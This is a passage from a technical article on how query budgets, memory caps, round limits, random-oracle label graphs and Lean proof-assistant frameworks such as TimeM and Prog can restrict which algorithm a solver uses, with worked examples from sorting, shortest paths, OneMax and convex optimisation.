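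If the task does ask for the order, Dijkstra's algorithm with a suitable heap is *universally optimal*, as Haeupler, Hladík and colleagues (2023) proved in *Universal Optimality of Dijkstra via Beyond-Worst-Case Heaps*. On any network, when each algorithm is timed on the lengths that are hardest for it, Dijkstra's algorithm takes at most a constant factor more time than any other, even one designed for that network alone. With small additions, the same holds for the number of comparisons.

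A budget for Dijkstra's algorithm has to allow for the particular heap it uses. Suppose a network has a chain of *r* points and *t* separate points linked directly to the start, and the whole chain is shorter than any of those *t* links. With the usual Fibonacci heap, removing each point of the chain can take on the order of log *t* steps, because the other *t* points are still in the heap. With the heap of Haeupler and colleagues, the number of steps depends only on how many items entered after the one being removed, so each point of the chain takes a constant number of steps.

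Requiring the order still doesn't force a solver to use Dijkstra's algorithm. On a sparse network, the solver could compute the distances with the method of Duan and colleagues and then merge-sort them. The total is on the order of *n* log *n*, the same as Dijkstra's bound, so a budget with a large enough constant factor admits both. Haeupler and colleagues give a recursive variant that is also universally optimal and doesn't always finalise points in order of distance.

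Several preprints have since lowered the bounds for distances alone. Cai's *Uniform Guarded Bootstrapping for Topology-Sensitive Directed Shortest Paths* (2026) reports a bound only slightly above *n* √(log *n*) on sparse networks. Gholami and Hajiaghayi's *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) reports an expected time on the order of *m* + *n* log log log *n* for networks whose links run both ways. Cai also defines, for each network, the smallest number of additions and comparisons with which a program written for that network can always succeed. This is the network's tight budget, which is zero for the star.

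These bounds leave out constant factors, which decide whether a program fits under an actual budget. For a million points, log₂ *n* is about 20 and its two-thirds power is about 7.4, but a more complicated algorithm could easily lose that advantage through larger constant factors. The new algorithms are also much harder to write and verify than Dijkstra's, so a model would not make its task easier by using one. The easy substitute is Bellman-Ford, which goes through all the links repeatedly until no distance improves. On a network of 1,000 points and 3,000 links, it can need nearly 3 million additions and as many comparisons if the shortest routes are long and it takes the links in an unlucky order. Dijkstra's algorithm with an ordinary binary heap needs at most about 51,000 queries, so a budget of 100,000 leaves ample room for it and for algorithms not yet discovered.

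## What does a query count miss when computation between queries is free?

A solver that can read every item of a list can then look for duplicates with a double loop on its own copy, without making more queries. For any task, a query budget large enough to reveal the whole input cannot exclude any algorithm, however slow.

A *graph* consists of points, called vertices, and edges that join some pairs of them. If the query is "does an edge join *i* and *j*?", a solver can learn a whole graph of *n* vertices with *n*(*n* − 1)/2 queries. For example, to find the largest *clique*, a set of vertices in which an edge joins every pair, in a graph of 40 vertices, a solver can make 780 queries and then check all 1.1 trillion sets of vertices without querying again. A more refined algorithm that also starts by reading the whole graph can produce an identical transcript.

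Lowering the budget isn't always possible, because some tasks require the solver to learn the whole graph. One is deciding whether a graph is connected, meaning that a path of edges leads from each vertex to every other. An adaptive interactor can deny an edge whenever the graph could still be connected without it. The confirmed edges then can't connect all the vertices while the solver has yet to ask about some pair. If they did, that pair would close a loop with some of them, and the interactor would have denied the last edge of the loop that the solver asked about, since the unasked pair could have replaced it. The solver therefore can't know the answer until it has asked about every pair, so any budget that leaves the task solvable allows every algorithm for it.

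### The same problem in black-box optimisation

In *black-box optimisation*, a solver looks for the best candidate solution and learns about candidates only by submitting one and receiving its score. Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2003) wanted a theory of general search methods that excluded algorithms specialised for one problem. In *Upper and Lower Bounds for Randomized Search Heuristics in Black-Box Optimization*, they counted the queries a solver makes until it first submits an optimal candidate.

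In Droste and colleagues' version of the clique problem, a candidate is a set of vertices, and its score is its size if it is a clique and zero otherwise. A solver can learn the graph by querying each pair of vertices, and then needs only one more query to submit the clique it has computed. Yet the problem is *NP-hard*, which means that an algorithm that solved it in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of *n*) would yield one for a huge class of problems that researchers believe to be intractable. Droste and colleagues concluded that their model was "too generous".

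Droste and colleagues considered allowing only polynomial time between queries. This excludes the exhaustive search for cliques, but a solver can still reconstruct the graph and run a specialised algorithm if a fast one exists, as one does for maximum matching, the task of pairing off as many vertices as possible along edges. They therefore also proposed a memory limit, under which the solver keeps only a fixed number of earlier candidates and their scores.

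Researchers compare such restrictions on a test function called *OneMax*. The interactor holds a hidden string of *n* bits, the solver submits a string of the same length, and the score is the number of positions where the two agree. *Randomised local search* flips one random bit of its current string and keeps the change if the score rises. When *k* bits are wrong, it picks one of them with probability *k*/*n*, so the next correction takes *n*/*k* queries on average. If half the bits are wrong at the start, the total is about

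$$n\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n/2}\right),$$

or 6,790 queries for a thousand bits.

A solver with free computation needs far fewer queries. Erdős and Rényi showed in 1963 that it can submit on the order of *n*/log *n* random strings and deduce the hidden string from the scores, as Doerr explains in the survey *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018). With five bits, four queries fixed in advance are enough to distinguish all 32 possible strings. For example, if the solver submits 11111, 11010, 10110 and 01110 and receives scores of 3, 1, 1 and 3, only 01101 fits. For a thousand bits, leaf counting gives a lower bound of about 100 queries. Known strategies need roughly twice this bound when *n* is large.

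### What each restriction removes

A polynomial time limit doesn't help on OneMax, because a fast way of deducing the string from the scores exists.

Doerr describes a solver that can remember only one string and its score but still needs only on the order of *n*/log *n* queries. Droste and colleagues expected simple methods such as randomised local search to be the best possible under this memory limit, which seems to prevent a solver from combining hundreds of replies. The solver Doerr describes works on about √*n* positions of the string at a time and stores scores in other positions. After each query that gathers information, it makes another whose only purpose is to write the last score into the string it keeps.

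The same limit greatly increases the number of queries needed on other tasks. Storch constructed a task in which the scores of two particular strings reveal the best string only when combined. A solver that can store two strings needs at most three queries, while one that can store only one needs exponentially many.

Another restriction replaces scores with rankings. In the test function *BinaryValue*, each matching position adds a different power of two to the score, and the solver doesn't know which position has which power. The binary digits of a score show which powers are present, so a solver needs at most 12 queries for a thousand bits. If it learns only how its strings rank, it needs more than 999. Doerr and Winzen (2011), in *Ranking-Based Black-Box Complexity*, showed that rankings raise the query count from order log *n* to order *n* on BinaryValue but leave it at order *n*/log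 *n* on OneMax. On OneMax, the middle-ranked of many random strings almost certainly has about half its bits right, so the solver can convert the ranks around it back into scores.

*Black-Box Search by Unbiased Variation* (Lehre and Witt, 2010) studies solvers that cannot write their own queries. The solver picks an earlier string without access to its bits, and specifies a random change that treats all positions the same and does not distinguish zeros from ones, such as flipping three random bits. The interactor makes the change and returns the score. Lehre and Witt proved that such a solver needs at least on the order of *n* log *n* queries for any function with a single best string. Even if the best string is written into the solver's code, the solver has to reach it through random changes. On OneMax the minimum is about 6,650 queries for a thousand bits, leaving out smaller terms, so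 randomised local search is close to optimal.

The query count still excludes computation under this restriction. For example, splitting *n* different numbers into two groups whose sums are as close as possible is NP-hard. According to Doerr, a solver can learn the numbers with on the order of *n* log *n* queries, find the best split without making any queries, and then assemble it with about as many queries as it used to learn the numbers.

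| Restriction | A solver it removes | A solver that remains | Order of queries for OneMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Learns the input, then computes | *n*/log *n* |
| Polynomial time between queries | Exhaustive search for a clique | Learns the graph, then runs a fast matching algorithm | *n*/log *n* |
| One stored string and score | One that stores all its replies | Writes notes into its queries | *n*/log *n* |
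| Rankings instead of scores | One that reads the digits of a score | Works out scores from many ranks | *n*/log *n* |
| Unbiased changes to one string | One that submits a computed answer directly | Computes the answer, then assembles it | *n* log *n* |

The last restriction is much weaker if a change may combine two earlier strings. The solver can then keep two strings that agree on the bits it has settled and differ on the rest. This pair again records its progress, and the solver finishes OneMax with on the order of *n* queries. If a change may combine any number of strings, the restriction has no effect on the query count.

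Restrictions can raise the number of queries more together than separately. If a solver can store only one string and sees only rankings, it learns from each query only whether the new string is better, worse or equal, so OneMax takes on the order of *n* queries. Some researchers also require the solver to keep the better of its strings. That rule excludes *simulated annealing*, a standard method that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a dead end. Doerr cites tasks on which the rule makes the number of queries exponentially larger. Adding restrictions until every artificial solver fails may therefore exclude good methods too.

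### Charging for moves

In sorting, merge sort and binary insertion sort make the same number of comparisons in the worst case, so the comparison budget could not separate them, but a limit on moves can. Suppose the items stay in 1,000 numbered cells behind the interface, which also has 1,000 spare cells. The solver can compare two cells or copy one cell's contents to another, and each copy counts as a *move*.

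Merge sort performs 999 merges on a thousand items. In the worst case, each merge makes one comparison fewer than the number of items it merges. These comparisons total 8,977, so the merged lists contain 8,977 + 999 = 9,976 items in total. If each merge copies its items to spare cells and back, merge sort makes 19,952 moves on every list of a thousand items.

Binary insertion sort makes room for each new item by shifting all the larger items already sorted. On a reversed list, every earlier item is larger, so the shifts number 0 + 1 + … + 999 = 499,500. Taking each new item out and putting it back adds 1,998 moves, for a total of 501,498. A shuffled list needs about half as many. So on both kinds of list, a budget of 50,000 moves allows merge sort but rules out binary insertion sort.

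The result depends on what counts as a move. One measure of disorder that Droste and colleagues discuss is the smallest number of *jumps* that sort a list, where a jump takes out one item and reinserts it anywhere. If the interface offers jumps and counts each one as a move, binary insertion sort needs at most 999. A merge sort that merges by jumps needs 4,932 on a reversed list, because each merge relocates half its items. Binary insertion sort would then fit within a smaller budget than merge sort, even though it is the algorithm the author wants to exclude.

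Counting copies doesn't solve the problem either, because the solver can do all the shifting in its own memory. It numbers the items from 1 to 1,000 and runs binary insertion sort on a private list of these numbers, querying the interface only for comparisons. Once it knows the order, it copies each item to its place among the spare cells and then back, which takes 2,000 copies. Keeping the items behind the interface doesn't prevent this, because the comparisons reveal their order.

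A time limit would not rule out a program that shifts 250,000 numbers, because an ordinary computer can do that in about a millisecond. Whether a program met a limit that short would depend on the machine and the programming language. Doerr also objects that a time limit mixes two measures of difficulty. Time limits do work against exhaustive search. For example, a limit of a few seconds rules out searching every set for the largest clique among 40 vertices, which takes about 18 minutes at a billion sets per second.

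The private list takes memory, however. Recording an arbitrary order of a thousand items requires at least 8,530 bits, which equals the leaf-counting bound on comparisons. A merge sort that leaves the items in their cells needs to store only a few cell numbers for each of its ten levels of halving, which fits easily into 1,000 bits. With a memory cap of 1,000 bits and a budget of 50,000 moves, a solver can no longer sort the whole list privately. It could encode notes in the arrangement of the items, but it would use moves to write them and comparisons to read them. It could also sort blocks of a hundred items privately and merge the blocks through the interface, which an author might accept because the program still merges.

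### Capping what the solver remembers

The definition in the first section let the solver compute each query from the complete transcript. A memory cap replaces the transcript with a note $m_t$ of at most $M$ bits:

$$q_t = S_{\text{qry}}(m_{t-1}), \qquad m_t = S_{\text{upd}}(m_{t-1}, q_t, r_t), \qquad |m_t| \le M.$$

The solver computes each query from its current note, then computes a new note from the old note, the query and the reply. A judge could enforce this by restarting the solver before each step and giving it only the permitted data. *Efficient Convex Optimization Requires Superlinear Memory* (Marsden, Sharan and colleagues, 2022) uses this definition, which places no limit on time or memory during a step. It counts every bit the solver carries forward, including notes hidden in old queries, whereas a cap on the number of stored strings does not.

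They studied how to minimise a *convex* function of *d* variables, meaning one whose graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. The solver must find a point in a ball of radius 1 where the function is within ε of its lowest value in that ball. Between any two points in the ball, the function's value changes by at most the distance between them. For each query, the solver chooses a point and receives the function's value and slope there.

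Two families of methods solve this problem. *Gradient descent* repeatedly steps downhill and stores little more than its current point. A *cutting-plane method* uses the slope to determine which side of a flat surface contains the minimum, discards the other side, and queries near the middle of what remains, much like the solver that sorts from counterexamples. It has to store the cuts.

| Method | Order of queries | Order of memory in bits |
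|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1/ε² | *d* log(1/ε) |
| Best cutting-plane methods | *d* log(1/ε) | *d*² log(1/ε) |

With a thousand variables and an ε of 0.001, gradient descent takes on the order of a million queries, and a cutting-plane method takes on the order of 10,000. An author who wants a program to use gradient descent can't exclude cutting planes with a query budget, because any budget large enough for gradient descent also allows cutting planes. But gradient descent needs roughly a thousandth of the memory, so a memory cap set between the two methods' requirements can exclude the known cutting-plane methods.

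Marsden and colleagues proved that no undiscovered method can combine the low query count with very little memory. For some accuracy no finer than a fixed power of 1/*d*, and any δ from 0 to 1/4, a solver must use at least

$$d^{\,1.25-\delta}\ \text{bits} \qquad\text{or on the order of}\qquad d^{\,1+4\delta/3}\ \text{queries},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors in the second figure. The theorem also covers solvers that flip coins, provided they succeed with probability at least 2/3.

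The proof uses a function whose value is the larger of two parts. The first part is high unless the query point is nearly at right angles to each of *d*/2 random directions. The second part contains a further sequence of directions that the solver must find to reach lower values. Storing the first *d*/2 directions takes about *d*²/2 bits. A solver with enough memory finds them once, using on the order of *d* queries, and then keeps every later query nearly at right angles to them. A solver with less memory loses most of them and has to find them again.

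A simpler game isolates this tradeoff between memory and queries. A player sees the *d*/2 directions, writes a note about them, and must later produce *k* vectors perpendicular to all of them, with none close to a linear combination of the others. A note of about *dk* bits can hold the vectors themselves. If the note is shorter by a large enough constant factor, the player must ask for at least *d*/5 of the directions again to win with probability 2/3.

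Later work proved that a fast method needs more memory than previously shown. *Quadratic Memory is Necessary for Optimal Query Complexity in Convex Optimization* (2023) showed that it needs about *d*² bits. Menart, Nikolov and Shamir (2026), in *Stronger Memory-Query Tradeoffs for Convex Optimization*, proved that a solver with *m* bits needs on the order of *d*²/√*m* queries, even if it is randomized, again ignoring logarithmic factors. They also found a sharp threshold for deterministic solvers. A known cutting-plane method uses on the order of *d*² log(1/ε) bits and *d* log(1/ε) queries. With only about *d*²/log *d* bits, any deterministic solver needs on the order of *d*^(4/3) queries. For a thousand variables, that is ten times as many queries as the cutting-plane method uses, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

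These theorems leave out constant factors, so they don't give an author an exact memory cap for a particular *d*. As with query counts, the author would have to measure how much memory the wanted and unwanted methods use. A cap set this way still allows more than one algorithm. Marsden and colleagues mention several other memory-saving methods, such as *conjugate gradients*, which combines the current slope with the previous step, so it needs to store only a few vectors.

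## Can an interface force the order of the steps as well as their number?

An interface can force an order on a solver's queries if the solver needs the reply to one query before it can write the next. Neither a query budget nor a memory cap determines the order.

### Pointer chasing

In *pointer chasing*, each reply gives the place to look next. *An Exact Rounds-versus-Queries Trade-off for Pointer Chasing, Machine-Checked in Lean 4* (Huseynzade, 2025) studies a version with *k* tables of *m* cells, each holding a number from 0 to *m* − 1. The solver starts at cell 0 of the first table, and each number it reads gives the cell to read in the next table. It must determine whether the last number is nonzero. For example, with three tables, if cell 0 of the first holds 2, cell 2 of the second holds 3, and cell 3 of the third holds 2, the answer is yes.

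For ten tables of 1,000 cells, the smallest possible budget is ten reads, and only one decision tree can solve the problem within it. If the solver reads any cell other than the next one on the chain, the chain may not pass through that cell, and the solver would then have too few reads left to finish.

A somewhat larger budget lets the solver waste reads but not skip steps. Call a batch of queries that the solver sends before seeing any of their replies a *round*. Huseynzade proved that with at most *d* rounds, where *d* is between 1 and *k*, the smallest sufficient number of reads is exactly

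$$(k-d)\,m + d .$$

To finish in nine rounds instead of ten, the solver has to read a whole table to cover a step whose address it doesn't know yet. This raises the minimum from 10 reads to 1,009, and each further round removed adds another 999.

The lower bound uses Huseynzade's adaptive interactor, which answers every read off the chain with the cell's own number. A fully read table therefore passes the chain through unchanged and reveals nothing. If the interactor replied 0 instead, a solver that had read a whole table of zeros would know where the chain goes next without knowing where it entered. When the solver reads the next cell on the chain, the interactor directs the chain to a cell the solver has not read, as long as a later table still has one.

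If the tables are small, a program can still avoid following the chain step by step by reading every cell. *Quantum advantage and lower bounds in parallel query complexity* (2024) considers a chain of *k* steps through a single table of *N* cells, with *p* queries per round. A deterministic solver needs the smaller of *k* and *N*/*p* rounds, up to a constant factor. With a million cells and 100,000 queries per round, a program can read the whole table in ten rounds, which is enough to solve a chain of a thousand steps.

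### Labels too long to guess

Long random addresses prevent this. Suppose the interactor holds a random oracle, which is a function *H* that assigns an independent random 64-bit string, called a *label*, to every possible input. The solver receives a starting label $L_0$ and must return $L_k$, where each $L_i$ is $H(L_{i-1})$. Reading all 2^64 addresses at a billion queries a second would take more than 580 years. The interactor doesn't need to store all the labels in advance, since it can draw each one when the solver first asks for it.

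Before the solver has received a label, it can only guess it, and each guess is right with probability 1 in 2^64. Block (2026), in *CS 594*, a set of lecture slides, adds up these chances. In a run with *q* queries and *n* labels, the probability that the solver uses any label before receiving it is at most

$$\frac{nq}{2^{64}} .$$

For a thousand labels and a billion queries, that is about one in 18 million.

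The interactor should choose the starting label itself. *Single-Query Verifiable Proof-of-Sequential-Work* (2022) bounds the probability that a solver produces a chain of *N* steps in *N* − 1 rounds when it may choose its own chain and send any number of queries per round. The bound is the number of queries times the total length in bits of the queries and the chain, divided by 2^64. For a million 64-bit queries, this is about one in 290,000. For a billion, it exceeds 1 and no longer limits the solver, so an author who lets solvers choose their own chain needs longer labels.

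### Graphs of labels

A chain allows one order only. A graph of labels can express a more general set of dependencies. Its edges run one way and never form a loop, and the *parents* of a vertex are the vertices with edges into it. The label of vertex *v* with parents $p_1$ to $p_d$ is

$$L_v = H(v, L_{p_1}, \dots, L_{p_d}) .$$

To get a vertex's label, the solver sends the vertex's number and the labels of its parents. If the solver sends a wrong label, it receives a useless random string.

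Dwork, Naor and Wee (2005), in *Pebbling and Proofs of Work*, used such a graph in a scheme to make junk email take more computation to send. Senders had to build a large table by a prescribed computation, but a different computation might have produced the same table with less work. Dwork, Naor and Wee solved this problem of algorithm substitution by defining the table's entries as labels.

The proof relies on *pebbling*, a game that researchers had long used to study how much memory a computation needs. A pebble on a vertex stands for a stored value. The player may put a pebble on a vertex only if all its parents have pebbles, so a vertex without parents can receive one at any time. The player may also remove a pebble at any time.

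In a graph of five vertices, vertex 1 has no parents, vertices 2 and 3 each have parent 1, vertex 4 has parents 2 and 3, and vertex 5 has parents 1 and 4. The solver must return the label of vertex 5. Here is one successful run.

| Query | Vertex | Labels sent | Label received | Pebbles afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | $L_1$ | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | 1, 2 |
| 3 | 3 | $L_1$ | $L_3$ | 2, 3 |
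| 4 | 4 | $L_2$, $L_3$ | $L_4$ | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | none | $L_1$ | 1, 4 |
| 6 | 5 | $L_1$, $L_4$ | $L_5$ | 5 |

The solver does not keep track of pebbles. The judge works out the last column from the finished transcript, which is why Dwork and colleagues call it an *ex post facto* pebbling.

1. Find every place in the transcript where a correct label appears, and note whether the solver sent it or received it there. Count the final answer as sending.
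2. When the solver queries a vertex with the correct labels of its parents, put a pebble on that vertex.
3. Keep the pebble for as long as the label's next appearance is one where the solver sends it. Remove the pebble if the label never appears again, or if the solver receives it again before sending it. After query 3, for example, vertex 1 loses its pebble because $L_1$ next appears as a reply, in query 5.
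4. Check that each placement was legal. In query 4 the solver sent $L_2$ and $L_3$, which it had received in queries 2 and 3. Each label's next appearance after that was in query 4, where the solver sent it, so by step 3 both vertices still had their pebbles.

The reasoning in step 4 applies to every query unless the solver correctly guesses a label it has never received. The probability of such a guess is at most 30 in 2^64 for five labels and six queries. It is about as unlikely that the solver gets a correct label from the wrong query by coincidence. Every other successful run corresponds to a legal pebbling, so the solver must query vertex 1 before vertices 2 and 3, both of these before vertex 4, and vertex 4 before vertex 5.

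### What the graph leaves open

The interface allows any legal pebbling. With a budget of five queries, the solver can't repeat a vertex, but it can still query vertices 2 and 3 in either order. It also has to keep $L_1$ until the end, so it stores three labels, or 192 bits, after the third query. The six-query run above never stores more than two labels, because the solver drops $L_1$ and queries it again.

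A memory cap can therefore determine which of the two routes a solver can use. If the cap is 150 bits, a solver on the five-query route has 42 bits too few to store three labels. Random labels can't be compressed, so by the counting argument of Dwork and colleagues, its chance of recovering all three is about one in 4 trillion.

On larger graphs, a solver that saves memory can need far more than one extra query. A *superconcentrator* has *N* inputs and *N* outputs, and any set of inputs connects to any equally large set of outputs by paths that share no vertices. In a stack of these graphs, a solver that stores fewer than *N* labels needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the depth of the stack.

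In *High parallel complexity graphs and memory-hard functions*, Alwen and Serbinenko (2015) proved a version for solvers that send many queries in one round. They add up the number of pebbles in each round. In the five-vertex graph, a solver can query vertices 2 and 3 together and finish in four rounds. Keeping $L_1$ throughout gives a total of 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, while dropping it after the second round and asking for it again alongside $L_4$ gives 6. For any graph, the solver's total memory use over time is at least proportional to the smallest such total times the length of a label.

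An author can also stop the solver from planning which labels to keep. *Data-Dependent Memory-Hard Functions* (2025) studies graphs in which some edges become known only during the run. For instance, the label of one vertex can determine which earlier vertex is the second parent of the next vertex.

### Which tasks can use labels

The pebbling argument applies only to computing labels, and few natural algorithms compute anything like them. One that doesn't is the usual algorithm for *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one word into another. It fills a grid in which each cell depends on the cells above, to the left, and diagonally above and to the left, so the graph is known in advance. But if the interactor returned the actual distances, a solver could skip ahead by guessing, since each cell either equals that diagonal neighbour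 or exceeds it by one.

Random labels would force the order in which the solver visits the cells, but they contain no information about the words, so a solver that knew the words could compute the distance by any method and collect the labels separately. To prevent this, the interactor could hide the words, compute the distances itself, and return labels that stand for them. But then the author would have written the algorithm into the interface, and the solver would only choose among the orders it allows.

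Merge sort's graph isn't known in advance, because each reply determines which two items the sort compares next. An interface that required labels from merge sort's merges would reject quicksort as well as bubble sort.

Tasks in which the solver already follows pointers are a better fit. Suppose a solver has to explore a network whose points have random 64-bit names, and can ask only for the neighbours of a point it names. It must work outwards from the starting point because it can't name a point it hasn't reached. It can still choose whether to explore nearby points first or follow one path as far as possible.

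### Capping the number of rounds

An author can also control the order by allowing many queries per round but only a few rounds. This limit prevents the long chain of dependent queries that labels force a solver to make.

Searching a sorted list of 999 items by binary search takes up to ten comparisons, each of which depends on the last. With a cap of three rounds, the solver can send nine comparisons at once, cut the list into ten parts, and repeat this on the part that contains the target. Three rounds are enough because 10 × 10 × 10 is 1,000. According to Huseynzade, Marc Snir proved in 1985 that with *p* comparisons per round the exact minimum number of rounds is log(*n* + 1)/log(*p* + 1), rounded up, so eight comparisons per round would not be enough here. Flipping coins saves at most a constant factor. Brânzei, Paparas and Recker (2020), in *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds*,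 showed that a randomised solver that always succeeds within *k* rounds still needs on the order of

$$k\,n^{1/k}$$

comparisons on average in the worst case.

Binary search can stay within a cap on rounds by merging several steps into one round. A solver can send all 15 comparisons (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) that its next four steps might need, then use the replies to work through those steps without further queries. Ten steps then fit into three rounds of 15, 15 and 3 comparisons. That makes 33 in total, so a total budget of 33 allows this version but a budget of 27 rules it out. *An Adaptivity Hierarchy Theorem for Property Testing* (Canonne and Gur, 2017) showed that on some tasks an extra round can save a great many queries, so merging steps in this way often takes many more queries.

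For sorting, the tightest cap on rounds leaves only the crudest algorithm. In a single round, a solver has to compare every pair, because any pair it skipped could be neighbours in the sorted order. With *k* rounds, a deterministic solver needs at least on the order of

$$n^{1+1/k}(\log n)^{1/k}$$

comparisons, as Brânzei and colleagues report from earlier work. A solver that flips coins can manage with order *n*^(1 + 1/*k*). For two rounds, it can pick 31 of a thousand items at random, compare them with all the others, and then compare every pair that falls into the same gap. This takes about 59,000 comparisons on average.

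With more rounds, sorting can keep the total number of comparisons within a constant factor of the minimum. *Sorting in PRAM, Parallel Comparison Model and Parallel External Memory Model* (Sajith, Panda and Senko, 2026) gives an algorithm that sorts in order log *n*/log *α* rounds with *nα* comparisons per round, which matches a known lower bound. If *α* is 2, the total is on the order of *n* log *n*, as in merge sort.

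Familiar algorithms differ widely in their number of rounds. Merge sort can do all the merges on one level at the same time, so each level takes only as many rounds as its longest merge. Binary insertion sort, as usually written, waits for each reply before making the next comparison. *Odd-even transposition sort*, a parallel relative of bubble sort, compares non-overlapping pairs of neighbours at the same time, then shifts the pairing by one place and repeats. The figures for a thousand items are as follows.

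| Method | Comparisons | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair at once | 499,500 | 1 |
| 31 random items, then pairs within gaps | about 59,000 on average | 2 |
| Odd-even transposition sort | 499,500 | 1,000 |
| Merge sort, level by level | 8,977 at worst | 1,990 at worst |
| Binary insertion sort | 8,977 at worst | 8,977 at worst |

A cap on rounds alone would work badly here, since a limit of 1,500 excludes this merge sort but admits a form of bubble sort. A cap of 2,000 rounds together with a budget of 20,000 comparisons admits merge sort and excludes the other four methods. This combination separates merge sort from binary insertion sort, which no worst-case budget on comparisons alone can do. It also admits quicksort, which can compare all the items with their pivots in one round per level and usually finishes in fewer than 50 rounds.

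However, heapsort as usually written fails this test because nearly all its comparisons depend on earlier ones. A merge sort that sends one comparison at a time also fails, so the author has to ask for a program that sends batches. Binary insertion sort could pass if a solver reworked it to search for the places of many items at once and then sort those that land in the same gap.

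## How can a proof assistant count queries that the solver cannot hide?

A contest interactor counts queries while the solver runs, whereas a proof assistant is used to prove that the solver stays within its query limit on every input. An ordinary Lean function from lists to lists doesn't record its comparisons, so either the function must return the count or the program must be written in a form that lets the comparisons be counted.

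### A counter the programmer increments

The simplest method is to return a number along with the answer. Yingchareonthawornchai (2025), in *Proposal on Time Complexity*, suggested this for CSLib, a Lean library of formalised computer science, which now includes it under the name *TimeM*. In simplified form:

```lean
structure TimeM (α : Type) where
  ret  : α      -- the answer
  time : Nat    -- the count
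```

An answer marked `pure` has a count of zero, `tick c` adds *c* to the count, and running two steps in sequence adds their counts. A type with rules like these for chaining steps is called a *monad*. To count comparisons, the programmer writes a tick next to each one. The following function inserts an item into its place in a sorted list, and insertion sort applies it to every item in turn.

```lean
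def place (x : Nat) : List Nat → TimeM (List Nat)
  | []      => pure [x]
  | y :: ys => do
      tick 1
      if x ≤ y then
        return x :: y :: ys
      else
        let rest ← place x ys
        return y :: rest
```

Inserting 3 into the list [1, 2] takes two comparisons, so the count is two. The author can then prove separately that `ret` is sorted and that `time` is within the budget. The idea dates back to at least 2008, when a paper documented *coq-quicksort-complexity*, a package for Rocq, another proof assistant. The package used monads to count chosen operations and proved worst-case and average-case bounds for quicksort.

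But the tick and the comparison are separate instructions, and a program can use either without the other:

```lean
def cheapSort (xs : List Nat) : TimeM (List Nat) := do
  let ys := bubbleSort xs
  return ys
```

Here `bubbleSort` is an ordinary Lean function. On a reversed list of a thousand items it makes at least 499,500 comparisons, but `time` is zero. Lean will accept a proof that `cheapSort` sorts every list and that its count is at most *n* log *n*. To make the count less suspicious, the programmer can add `tick 8977`, which matches merge sort's worst case for a list of this length.

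Shreyas Srinivas, a CSLib contributor, described this trick within hours of the proposal. Eric Wieser later pointed out that a program can also call a sort that ticks correctly, keep only its `ret`, and return that with a count of zero.

CSLib's *TimeM* documentation states that "time annotations are trusted" and that programmers must check by hand that they match the algorithm. The merge sort in CSLib's *MergeSort on a list* counts comparisons, but its type gives the program an order on the items, so any line could compare two items without counting the comparison. Srinivas also argued that no good formal definition of a "correctly annotated" program exists. Without one, an automatic checker has no criterion to check programs against.

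In the same discussion, Alex Meiburg thought ticks could count queries as long as only the function that fetches the data ticks. That requires taking the comparison away from the program, and CSLib contributors debated two ways to do this in February 2026.

### A program built from declared queries

Geoffrey Irving had already counted queries this way in Lean when he formalised a protocol for supervising AI systems by having them debate each other. His merge sort can compare items only by querying an oracle, so its queries give the count without any ticks in the code. He also proved the lower bound for comparison sorting in the same setting.

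Srinivas and Tanner Duve generalised the idea to arbitrary queries. Their approach starts with a declaration of which queries exist. As in Eberl's Isabelle proof, a program is then data, either a finished answer or a query with a function that gives the rest of the program for each reply. CSLib's *Free Monad* documentation describes this structure as a syntax tree kept separate from its interpretation. Srinivas's version is called *Prog*. The code below is simplified and omits helper functions.

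```lean
inductive SortQuery (α : Type) : Type → Type where
  | le (x y : α) : SortQuery α Bool

inductive Prog (Q : Type → Type) (β : Type) : Type 1 where
  | pure (b : β)
  | ask {ι : Type} (query : Q ι) (next : ι → Prog Q β)

def place (x : α) : List α → Prog (SortQuery α) (List α)
  | []      => pure [x]
  | y :: ys => do
      if ← le x y then
        return x :: y :: ys
      else
        let rest ← place x ys
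        return y :: rest

def insertionSort : List α → Prog (SortQuery α) (List α)
  | []      => pure []
  | x :: xs => do
      let sorted ← insertionSort xs
      place x sorted
```

A separate function acts as the interactor. It takes an order `r`, uses it to answer each query, and adds one to the count each time, so the programmer has no ticks to forget.

```lean
def run (r : α → α → Bool) : Prog (SortQuery α) β → β × Nat
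  | .pure b => (b, 0)
  | .ask (.le x y) next =>
      let (b, count) := run r (next (r x y))
      (b, count + 1)
```

With the usual order, running `insertionSort [3, 1, 2]` gives [1, 2, 3] and a count of three. With the reverse order, the same program gives [3, 2, 1] and a count of two.

The counter has to use the real reply to each query, which is easy to get wrong. Duve's first sketch, posted in December 2025, reported 12 comparisons for merge sort on [5, 3, 8, 6, 2, 7, 4, 1], but the actual number is 17. The sketch had one function to run the program and another to count its queries, and the counting function replied "no" to every comparison. It therefore counted the queries that merge sort would make on some other list. The `run` function above avoids this mistake because it computes the answer and the count together.

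Prog still allows cheating if the items are ordinary numbers. Fabrizio Montesi, who was reviewing the proposals for CSLib, asked what would stop a program from comparing two numbers directly instead of making a query. Wieser's answer was to write the program for an abstract type `α` that has no comparison, and to require a proof that it sorts correctly under every order. A program that ignores the replies and sorts numbers in the usual way returns [1, 2, 3] even when `r` is the reverse order, so nobody can prove it correct.

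The budget must also hold for every order. Suppose a program sorts numbers and the author proves its budget only for the usual order. The program can sort a thousand numbers privately, then use 999 queries to check that `r` puts each neighbouring pair in the same order. If the check fails, it runs merge sort through the interface. This program is correct under every order but makes only 999 queries under the usual one. If the budget must hold for every order, sorting privately gives no advantage, because the usual order may be unrelated to `r`.

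A Prog sorting program that meets both conditions is a decision tree, which makes it possible to prove lower bounds as well as upper bounds. The documentation for Algolean, the library that now contains Srinivas's work, lists such lower bounds among the framework's uses.

### A program that works in any monad

The second design, from a pull request by Kim Morrison, keeps the program as an ordinary function but doesn't tell it which monad it is running in. Montesi (2026), in *Algorithm frameworks (TimeM, cslib#372, cslib#376)*, compared the two using insertion sort. With a body filled in, Morrison's version looks like this:

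```lean
def place [Monad m] (cmp : α × α → m Bool) (x : α) :
    List α → m (List α)
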